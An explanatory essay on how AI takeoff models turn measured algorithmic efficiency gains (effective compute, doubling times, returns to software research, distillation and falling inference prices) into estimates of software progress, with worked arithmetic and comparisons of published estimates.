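# How takeoff models turn measured algorithmic efficiency into software progress

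## Effective compute, doubling times and the equation for software research

AI systems get better for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, or "compute", and developers learn to do more with the compute they have, through new model designs, better training methods and better data. Researchers usually measure the second kind of improvement, known as algorithmic progress or software progress, by how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that for language models this compute halves about every eight months.

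People who model AI takeoff use such figures for another purpose. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a large economic effect to being able to do nearly all cognitive work, and the modellers want to know how short it could be if AI systems did the research that improves AI. To model this, they have to convert the record of past efficiency gains into a software level that research raises and that in turn contributes to research. The choices they make in this conversion can determine whether their model predicts acceleration or a slowdown.

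### A better algorithm on the scaling curve

Many of these models start from one product. *Effective compute* is physical training compute times the *software level*:

E = C × S

C counts the arithmetic operations in a training run, in FLOP (floating-point operations). S has no units, and a modeller can set it to 1 in some base year. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses the product C × S, in which one FLOP run with 2025 software may count as much as ten run with 2020 software.

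A graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, shows what S does. With the software held fixed, more compute gives more capability, so the line slopes upward. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, describes a better algorithm as moving this line to the left. If the old software needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some score and a new training method needs a quarter of that, S has risen from 1 to 4. At the original 10^24 FLOP, the new method reaches a higher score, which the old software would have needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match, so the factor is also 4 when compute is held fixed.

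That works because the line kept its slope as it moved. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with scale, and no single S describes it. The two readings can also differ when developers train a small model on the outputs of a bigger one, which reduces the compute needed for an old result without making a new one possible.

### Converting a rate from one unit to another

Papers report the growth of S in different units. An eight-month doubling time means 12/8 = 1.5 doublings a year, so S multiplies by 2^1.5 = 2.83 each year. That is log10(2.83) = 0.45 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

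| Doubling time | Factor per year | OOMs per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| 7.6 months | 3.00 | 0.48 | 1.58 |
| 6 months | 4.00 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 3.6 months | 10.00 | 1.00 | 3.32 |

The doubling time for S equals the halving time for the compute requirement. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu define it this way in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), where effective compute doubles every 12 months if each year's innovations let developers reach a fixed level of performance with half the previous year's compute.

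The conversions are mostly useful for showing which published figures agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month estimate with another of around 3× a year and a guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and says all three are nearly the same. That is fair for the first two, but 4× a year means doubling every six months, and the difference compounds. After three years, S has grown by a factor of about 23 at the eight-month rate and 64 at the six-month rate.

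Effective compute is the product of physical compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If physical compute doubles every six months (two doublings a year) and software efficiency every eight (one and a half), effective compute doubles three and a half times a year, or about every 3.4 months. Ho and colleagues apply the same rule within software, modeling algorithmic progress as separate multipliers on a model's parameters and its training data. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times data, so the yearly doublings from these two sources also add. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, these gains alone would double effective compute every 8 months.

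Logarithms make it possible to calculate what share of progress came from algorithms and what share from physical compute, because they turn the product of the two gains into a sum. Extrapolating their trend over 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues get a gain of about 22,000 times from algorithms, alongside a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute. These gains are 4.3 and 6 OOMs, so algorithms supplied about 42 percent of the 10.3 total and physical compute about 58 percent. Dividing 22,000 by the combined gain of 22 billion would wrongly credit algorithms with one part in a million, even though the total would have been 22,000 times smaller without them. Using logarithms in the same way, Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, with about 20 percent of the algorithmic gains over those nine years, although its own factor was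 only about 7.

These are shares of effective compute, though. In the model that Ho and colleagues fitted, performance does not rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so they calculated shares of performance differently, by averaging each factor's contribution over the possible orders of adding the factors.

### The research equation

So far S has simply grown with the calendar. In a takeoff model it grows because somebody does research, and the usual way to write that down comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Applied to software it reads:

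dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

On the left is the speed at which the software level rises. R is the research input, meaning whatever the modeller thinks produces software progress: researchers, compute for experiments, or some blend of them. The constant a sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by S gives a form that is easier to read, with the proportional growth rate on the left:

(1/S) dS/dt = a R^λ S^(−β)

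The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. Doubling the research input doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why λ might be less than 1. Even if twice as many bakers just make a second identical loaf, two loaves feed more people than one, but two research teams that describe the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

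β (beta) covers what happens as the easy ideas run out. At β = 0 a constant research effort keeps S growing at a constant percentage rate forever. At β = 1 every doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same effort can buy, and S then climbs in a straight line. Anything above zero means that ideas get harder to find.

Measuring λ and β separately takes a lot of data. Their ratio is easier to get at. Suppose research input has been growing at a steady percentage rate for a long time and software has settled into steady growth as well. The left side of the second equation is then constant, so R^λ S^(−β) must be constant too. Take logarithms, differentiate with respect to time, and write g_R and g_S for the growth rates of research input and software:

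λ g_R − β g_S = 0, and so r = λ/β = g_S / g_R

This r is the *returns to software research*. In steady growth, cumulative research input rises at the same percentage rate as yearly input, so r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative input doubles. For one doubling of cumulative input, r is 1 if software doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

A measured doubling time gives r if the growth rate of research input is also known. Software with the eight-month doubling time doubles 1.5 times a year. If input doubles once a year, r = 1.5/1 = 1.5. If input doubles every six months, r = 1.5/2 = 0.75. The units cancel only if both growth rates are of the same kind, such as doublings per year. Year-on-year percentages do not work. Software that grows 2.83-fold in a year is up 183 percent and input that doubles is up 100 percent, which gives a quotient of 1.83 instead of the correct r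 of 1.5.

How far can one trust this division? Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the naive method and recommend it for rough calculations only. Outside steady growth one has to integrate the equation, which gives

S₂^β − S₁^β = β a ∫ R^λ dt

for the software levels S₁ and S₂ at two dates, with the integral running from the first date to the second. The whole path of research input between the dates matters here, and a ratio of average growth rates throws most of that path away. For the chess program Stockfish, where they had frequent data on both sides, dividing growth rates gave an r of about 2.4 and a full statistical fit gave 0.83. The two values lie on opposite sides of 1, which is the worst place to disagree.

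### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose that AI systems now do all the software research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research work, then research input is proportional to the software level: R = cS, with c standing for the stock of compute. Put that into the growth equation and the two powers of S combine:

(1/S) dS/dt = a c^λ S^(λ−β)

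The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as S rises. When λ is larger than β, so r is above 1, the growth rate rises with S and each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so software keeps improving but more and more slowly. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight months, the infinite series of doublings adds up to only 62 months. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls this hyperbolic growth, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No actual software will do that, so the equation has to fail before then. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, r is also 1.5, but each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the one before, and the series adds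 up to 39 months from the same start. So r determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, but how quickly they do so depends on λ and β separately.

The threshold of 1 is specific to the assumed feedback loop, R = cS. Erdil and colleagues model an economy in which output also funds more capital and capital is the research input. Growth there explodes once r plus capital's exponent in production exceeds 1, so a lower r is enough. Epoch AI points out that assuming a fixed stock of chips is cautious for the same reason, since c may well grow in practice. But if progress depends on test runs that need almost as much compute even as software improves, research input rises more slowly than S, and an r above 1 may not be enough for growth to explode.

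Trammell questions a different part of the equation, the assumption that λ is constant. If λ were fixed above zero, a large enough crowd of researchers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, which is implausible. His model puts a ceiling on how much research input can be useful at one time, and technology raises that ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the input, the usual test of whether r exceeds 1 still applies. If it rises more slowly than the input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may lift the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Nobody has yet measured how fast the ceiling rises, which seems a serious gap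 because automation would raise the number of researchers far beyond the historical range used to estimate λ.

### Four choices before a measured rate fits

To put a doubling time into this equation, a modeller has to choose what unit to measure S in, which research input to use, what S multiplies, and which gains to count.

The unit of S matters because the equation assumes that S grows exponentially when research input does, and many natural scores do not. Chess programs, for example, have Elo ratings, on which a fixed number of points corresponds to a fixed ratio of computing time. Erdil and colleagues therefore converted Stockfish's rating into an efficiency factor, at about 99 points per doubling, before fitting the equation. Using the raw rating as S would have produced different values of β and r from the same games.

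The data often don't include a good measure of research input. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day in one case and the number of authors publishing on a subject in others. They warn that a narrow count, such as the people on the leading projects, can grow much faster than a broad one while a field is young. Because g_R is the denominator of r, the faster-growing count gives a lower r.

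According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), S multiplies training compute in Davidson's model and in GATE, a later model from Epoch AI. The loop R = cS, however, depends on getting more research work from each chip that runs a finished model. A method that reduces the compute needed to train a model may not reduce the compute needed to run it. Epoch AI's figures for computer vision measure training efficiency, and Epoch AI says these figures do not exactly match what the loop requires.

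The eight-month figure covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. It excludes gains from later additions, such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step. Epoch AI guesses that software progress is around 10× a year with those gains included, compared with about 3× for pretraining alone. If research input is unchanged, using the higher figure instead of the lower multiplies r by the ratio of their logarithms, which is 2.1.

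## Same result for less compute, or a better result for the same compute

In May 2025 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecasts, needed a yearly growth rate for software to update that project's timelines. No single measurement was enough, so he collected those he could find and combined them by judgement, in what he described as rough notes. The notes mix two kinds of measurement. A *fixed-capability rate* is how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. A *frontier gain* is how much the best attainable result improves when the amount of compute stays the same. A takeoff model needs the frontier gain, but most of the available data are about fixed capability.

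### Lifland's table

For perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, Lifland used an estimate from Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every eight to nine months, which means efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year. He also looked by hand for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute. Three of his pairs are below, with the yearly factors recalculated from his compute figures and dates.

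| Older and newer model | Months between | Fall in training compute | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 5.9× | 2.8 |
| Chinchilla and Qwen-14B | 18 | 2.3× | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B | 7 | 7× | 28 |

DeepSeek-V3 did significantly better than GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so 2.8 is a lower bound for that pair. Chinchilla and Qwen-14B had nearly equal MMLU scores, 67.6 and 66.3 percent. Lifland estimated about 2.8 times a year for this pair, but his own compute figures give 1.7. GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B scored 40 and 39 percent on another test. A sevenfold fall in seven months compounds to a 28-fold fall over a full year, which also magnifies any error in the 7.

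Lifland then looked at successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The compute needed for a fixed score fell 3 to 10 times a year on two harder knowledge tests, and more than 10 times a year on maths and coding. He set aside estimates based on falling inference prices, which he thought distillation and other factors had inflated. From the remaining evidence, he concluded that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on perplexity and general benchmarks, and more than 10 times a year on maths and coding. He found no usable data for software tasks that a model carries out by itself over many steps, but he suspected that progress there was faster than on MMLU, because such tasks reflect more of the gains from post-training.

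To estimate gains at fixed compute, he used only Qwen, by far the best model family he could find. He expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. Two generations seven months apart showed a gain of almost 4, which compounds to nearly 11 a year. Another comparison, with slightly more compute, showed a gain of well over 2. Two comparisons across three-month gaps, which were not independent of each other, showed almost no gain. From these few data points, he guessed a gain of about 4 times a year.

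### From 4 to 6.3 times a year

Putting both kinds of evidence together, Lifland again arrived at about 4 times a year, mostly from general benchmarks with a little weight on maths and coding. But he thought these measurements missed something. Some advances are worth more the more compute a developer has, as the move from older recurrent networks to the transformer was, and he guessed that they might speed up progress by a third. He applied the third to the logarithm, which means multiplying 4 by its own cube root:

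4 × 4^(1/3) = 4 × 1.59 = 6.35

Lifland gives this as 6.3. The arithmetic is right but easy to misread, because the yearly factor rises by 59 percent while growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) rises by a third, from 0.60 to 0.80 OOMs a year. The doubling time falls from 6 months to 4.5. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, the adjustment also raises r by a third if research input stays the same. That is a large effect given how little evidence supports the adjustment. Lifland cited only some weak evidence in Ho and colleagues' paper and said he was highly uncertain about the adjustment's size.

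He estimated that physical training compute was growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, or 0.65 OOMs. Software's share of the growth in effective compute is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.65), or 55 percent, as he says. Without the adjustment for scale, it would be 48 percent.

The share also depends on the compute estimate. One calculation in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplies growth in spending (2.6 times a year) by growth in computation per dollar (1.35 times a year) to get compute growth of 3.5 times a year. That would put software's share at 60 percent. Converting a share into a rate depends on the compute estimate too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research each guessed that software supplied about half of recent progress. Lifland took this to mean software progress of about 4.5 times a year, since equal shares mean that software and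 compute grow by the same factor. If compute grows 3.5 times a year, the same guess would imply software progress of 3.5 times a year.

### When the two rates agree

Was Lifland entitled to average a fixed-capability rate with a gain at fixed compute? He was if the scaling lines are parallel, and a model from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, makes it easy to see why. They put 179 AI models on a single capability scale by combining scores from 38 benchmarks, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

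capability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is the slope of the scaling line and b is the quality of the software. Suppose a year of research raises b by Δb and leaves k alone. A lab with the same compute as before gains Δb in capability. A lab that only wants last year's capability needs e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Anyone who knows k can turn either figure into the other.

The estimate of the slope, k, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta applied the same recipe at several sizes within each generation. The average slope was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The slope is uncertain, and the central estimate ranges from a factor of 4 to a factor of 20 a year depending on which Llama generation is used to calculate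 it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also measured both rates directly. For fixed capability, they took narrow bands of the capability scale and tracked the compute needed to reach each one, which fell by a median factor of about 10 a year. For fixed compute, they grouped models with similar training compute and tracked the best ones over time. The median gain was about 0.4 capability units a year. With k at 0.168, that gain is equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, close to the factor of 10 from the first method.

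This supports parallel lines less than it seems to. The yearly factors for the bands ranged from 2 to 400. The gains at fixed compute ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, which would mean factors from about 2 to about 14,000 at the same k.

When the new line is steeper, the two rates differ. Suppose that old software gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, that new software gains 12, and that the two lines cross at 10^22 FLOP. To match an old model that used 10^23 FLOP, a developer with the new software needs about 1.5 times less compute. At 10^25 FLOP, the new software scores 6 points higher than the old, and the old software would need 4 times as much compute to match it. A researcher who tracks the compute needed to reach the old model's score would report a 1.5-fold gain, while a lab at the frontier has made a 4-fold gain. Lifland's cube root was an attempt to account for this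 kind of difference.

The data on released models are not enough to show whether the lines are parallel. Ho, Denain and colleagues had too few frontier models at different scales to test this. In the 2024 study of perplexity, Ho and colleagues tried letting the slopes in their model change over time, which predicted held-out results about as well as keeping them constant.

### Cheap copies of expensive models

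Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", also makes the two rates differ. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a student that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. This reduction is thirty- to fortyfold only because it excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

The compute saved by distillation counts as software progress in a fixed-capability measurement, even though frontier capabilities haven't improved. If the largest training runs so far have used 10^25 FLOP, distillation doesn't give anyone a better model for 10^25 FLOP, because there is no better model to use as the teacher.

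Comparing models at equal compute doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as its GPT-3 from 2020 and does far better on MMLU. From this, Epoch AI calculates an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. But by 2025 developers had much larger models, and OpenAI could have distilled gpt-oss-20b from one. Lifland had the same worry about Qwen. He left out the generation whose documents mention distillation, but he couldn't rule it out for the earlier ones. A gain at fixed compute is a frontier gain only at the top of the compute range, where nobody has a stronger model to distill from.

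It is hard to tell how much distillation adds to the published rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated 6 times a year without the models they took to be distilled and 5 times a year with them, so distillation does not seem to drive their result. But developers often do not disclose how they trained a model, and even a leading model may be distilled from another. For example, OpenAI may have distilled its reasoning model o3 partly from GPT-4.5.

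Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, uses "catch-up" for the fall in compute needed to reach existing capabilities and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier. Scher sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models from catch-up, since developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. That seems right if the question is how soon other labs can reproduce a capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a technique that helps every lab equally doesn't shrink a tenfold gap in compute. Distillation can narrow the gap because the leading lab has no better model to learn from.

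Takeoff models estimate how much better AI can become on a fixed or slowly growing stock of chips. A method that reproduces last year's best model with a tenth of the training compute helps if it produces a better model when given the full amount. It does so when the scaling lines for the old and new methods are parallel and the gain doesn't come from distillation. A distillation method won't produce a better model this way, but it may still add research labour by reducing the compute needed to run each copy. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore consider the gain at fixed compute especially important for questions about a software intelligence explosion, in which capabilities improve massively without much more compute.

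Progress at the frontier can be faster than catch-up, although Scher notes that catch-up benefits from distillation and from knowing that someone has already shown a result to be possible. If extra compute improves results less and less at the frontier, matching a given software improvement would take an enormous increase in compute, so the frontier gain could be larger.

### Three measurements that models borrow

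Many takeoff models take their rate from one of three older studies, all of which measure fixed capability.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained open-source versions of well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each one needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, on ImageNet. Between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed fell 44-fold, or a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. The result is sensitive to small choices, such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

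In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to 124 vision systems and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. They preferred this approach to measuring progress at a single accuracy target because the result depends heavily on the target chosen. In their model, the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halves every 0.67 months. These rates are equivalent to yearly reductions by factors of about 3 and about 250,000. The second factor is so large mostly because early systems might have needed almost any amount of compute to reach 88 percent.

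Ho and colleagues studied about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by perplexity on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of annotated text. In their preferred statistical model, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but they caution that they do not see a saving that large anywhere in the data, and that the trend does not show that very small models could match much larger ones.

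Hernandez and Brown argued that their method understates progress because it measures only the gains made after a capability first exists. AlexNet did something no earlier system had done, and matching it by enlarging the systems of 2011 would have taken far more compute. The 44-fold figure excludes that saving. They guess that scaling up DQN, a simple game-playing network, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo or more. This is also why they define effective compute counterfactually, as the compute developers would have needed to scale up 2012 models to 2018 capabilities, which nobody actually did.

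### Newer estimates

In February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, published a survey of the estimates for Epoch AI. Most of the newer estimates are higher than the eight-month figure, but *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) stays close to it. Unusually, its model makes algorithmic progress depend on investment in compute, which rules out a software-only explosion.

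| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining only | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, slope from Llama | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 |
| Same paper, direct observation | Mostly pretraining | 10 | 2–400 |
| Same paper, regression on compute and date | Mostly pretraining | 20 | 7–40 |
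| Scher, overall guess | Catch-up, mostly pretraining | 20 | 2–200 |
| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges for the two overall guesses are 80 percent intervals, while the range for direct observation runs from the lowest result to the highest.

Scher's guess is based on the least compute that any model had needed to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher tracked how this minimum changed from 2023 to 2025 for a series of scores. It fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of 57, which Scher rounds to 60. The factors for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000.

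Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that some of the lines start from models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers, in his view, made up for inefficient software with a lot of compute, so almost any successor looks efficient. Scher reran the calculation without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the weighted average dropped to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that those models were not the main cause, but he still thinks the figures overstate catch-up, because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and because newer models use more compute when they answer. The two disagreed less about the trend than about what it measures. Scher forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall 20-fold over a year, and Shah forecast about 13-fold.

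The post-training part of Ho's guess is based on little public data. As of November 2026, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, had no later estimate of the overall rate. All these figures are statistically weak because samples are small, compute and algorithms improved together, and many training budgets are themselves estimates. Ho also reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the 2024 study may have overstated the growth rate as much as ninefold because it assumed that every lab had equally good software on a given date.

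Ho finds it hard to reconcile a tenfold yearly efficiency gain with the changes researchers have made. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its software should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks that better training data explain much of the difference, along with gains that grow with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a much lower figure for the core learning algorithm alone, with improvements in designs, optimisers and the like, excluding the transformer itself, probably totalling less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The two views are compatible if most of the remaining gains came from data and post-training.

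Ho's interval is very wide for a takeoff model. If research input doubles once a year, software progress of 2x a year gives an r of 1, his best guess gives 3.3, and 50x a year gives 5.6. If input doubles every six months, these values become 0.5, 1.7 and 2.8, which fall on both sides of the threshold for accelerating progress. Ho also defines software progress by the compute needed for an unchanged capability, so a modeller who uses his figure for S assumes that the frontier has moved just as fast.

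## Cheaper training and cheaper running

AI companies often keep their training budgets secret but publish what they charge customers to run their models, so prices offer a second source of evidence about software progress. Prices are also more directly relevant to the feedback loop than training compute is, because the compute needed to run each AI researcher limits how many a stock of chips can support. But a modeller who converts falling prices into training gains can easily be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

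### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI studied prices per token (a word or part of a word) using six benchmarks and data up to February 2025. It treated each new record score on a benchmark as a threshold, then fitted an exponential trend to the prices of the models that were the cheapest yet to reach it. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. The median fall across all the trends was 50-fold a year, although the 40-fold figure is sometimes mistaken for the median, and the range was 9-fold to 900-fold. When Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards, the median was 200-fold a year.

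Even for a single level of capability, the measured fall in price depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI's fitted prices imply that GPT-4-level performance became about 16 times cheaper a year on MMLU, 36 times on the coding test HumanEval, and 70 to 80 times on hard maths problems and in Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The fastest trend, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, covers only seven months.

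The study left out reasoning models, which can cost a lot per answer even at a low price per token because they write many more tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the earlier study less than ideal evidence because of this omission and because developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks. It estimates that the cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In one of its examples, a score of about 27 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, but the cost fell only about threefold because the newer model had a higher price per token.

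In September 2026 Epoch AI published a fuller update. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it had fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), puts the fall at 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for maths. The cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is a fall in profit margins.

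Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a far slower price decline across the whole market. His index, which relates list prices to a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks, fell only about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all in the last six months of that period. The two results are compatible because Roodman followed the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu averaged over models that few cost-conscious buyers would choose. A lab trying to run as many AI researchers as possible would pick the cheapest adequate model, so Roodman's measure is closer to what a takeoff model needs. But a lab that runs its own models pays for the computation, and list prices reflect that cost only indirectly.

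### Why 40 times cheaper does not mean 1,600 times less training

The compute needed to process one token is roughly proportional to a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Training compute is proportional to parameters times training data. Developers who want the most capability from a fixed training budget increase parameters and data in proportion, so training compute grows as the square of the parameter count. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to infer that runtime compute grows as the square root of training compute.

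With N for parameters and C for training compute, the naive conversion is:

price ∝ N and C ∝ N², so a 40-fold fall in price means a 40² = 1,600-fold fall in C

Squaring the factor doubles the growth rate, from 1.6 to 3.2 OOMs a year, so it would also double r. Most estimates based on training compute itself are between 3 and 20 times a year.

The conversion can fail badly. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 cost $0.48 in December 2024, 78 times less. Squaring that ratio gives a 6,100-fold fall in training compute, but DeepSeek-V3 took only about 5.9 times less than GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 also scored better, so the true gain was larger than 5.9-fold, but surely not a thousand times larger.

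Much of the discrepancy comes from how developers train small models. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may overtrain it, making it smaller than is optimal for the training budget and training it on much more data. Cutting parameters 40-fold cuts training compute 40-fold if the data stay the same, but not at all if the data grow 40-fold. Within limits, a developer can do this without changing its software, so the price falls while S stays the same.

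Distillation also makes models cheaper to run, but it requires a larger teacher model. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so a cheap model that matches GPT-4 on a science benchmark may not match it on most other tasks. Epoch AI warns that developers sometimes train on benchmark questions by accident or use their knowledge of a benchmark to guide training, and that this seems to have become more common since 2024.

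Better chips and lower profit margins also reduce prices, even when the model stays the same. The naive conversion treats these savings as if they came from smaller models, then squares them. For example, a 1.4-fold gain in chip performance per dollar would appear as a twofold gain in training efficiency.

### Algorithms, hardware and margins

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025 among the models with the best combinations of price and performance. To remove the effect of margins, they looked at open-weight models, which sellers can't mark up much because anyone can download and run them. Finally, they divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 30 percent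 a year, and attributed the rest to algorithms. The table shows the yearly factors implied by their estimates.

| Cause of the fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Margins and other market effects | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (the remainder) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All causes together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The two remainders agree well, but both are uncertain, with 90 percent intervals of about 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME. If companies with closed models had better techniques, the method would count that advantage as a margin. The result also depends on selecting the models with the best value. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues think the developers of the other models were probably pursuing other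 goals, such as speed.

The hardware figure seems sound as a measure of computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chips have improved 1.49-fold a year on that measure since 2023, and using that rate would lower the remainders only to about 3.1. But computation per dollar may be the wrong measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. One possible reason is that newer chips are better at running agents than their raw computing power suggests. If that is true, and was also true in 2024 and 2025, some of the threefold gain came from hardware.

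"Algorithms" is also a broad category here, covering better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Even this adjusted figure therefore can't be squared to get a training gain.

### What a training gain does to running costs

Suppose new software reduces the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of k. A developer who wants the same capability as before can divide both parameters and data by √k. The model then takes √k times less compute to run, so a 16-fold reduction in training compute gives a 4-fold reduction in running compute.

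The developer could instead use the full training budget to train a stronger model. In the simplest case, this model has as many parameters as the old one, so each token takes the same amount of compute to generate. If it also generates more reasoning tokens per answer, each answer takes more compute.

The square root assumes that the new software improves the use of parameters and of data equally. Ho and colleagues' model has separate multipliers for the two, and the result changes if the whole gain comes from one of them. Here is what happens to the cost per token after a 16-fold training gain, if the developer always chooses the best size for the training budget:

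| Source of the 16-fold gain | Same capability as before | Same training compute as before |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data equally | 4 times cheaper | Unchanged |
| Data only | Unchanged | 4 times dearer |
| Parameters only | 16 times cheaper | 4 times cheaper |

In the data-only case, the new method learns as much from one example as the old one did from 16. To reach the old capability, the developer trains a model of the same size on a sixteenth of the data, and running it costs the same as before. With the full budget, the best choice is a model 4 times larger, trained on a quarter of the original data.

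Nobody knows which row is most accurate. Anson Ho writes for Epoch AI that when he and his co-authors tried to divide software progress between the two, most of it came from data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. If most of the progress did come from data, running costs would fall by less than the square root of the training gain.

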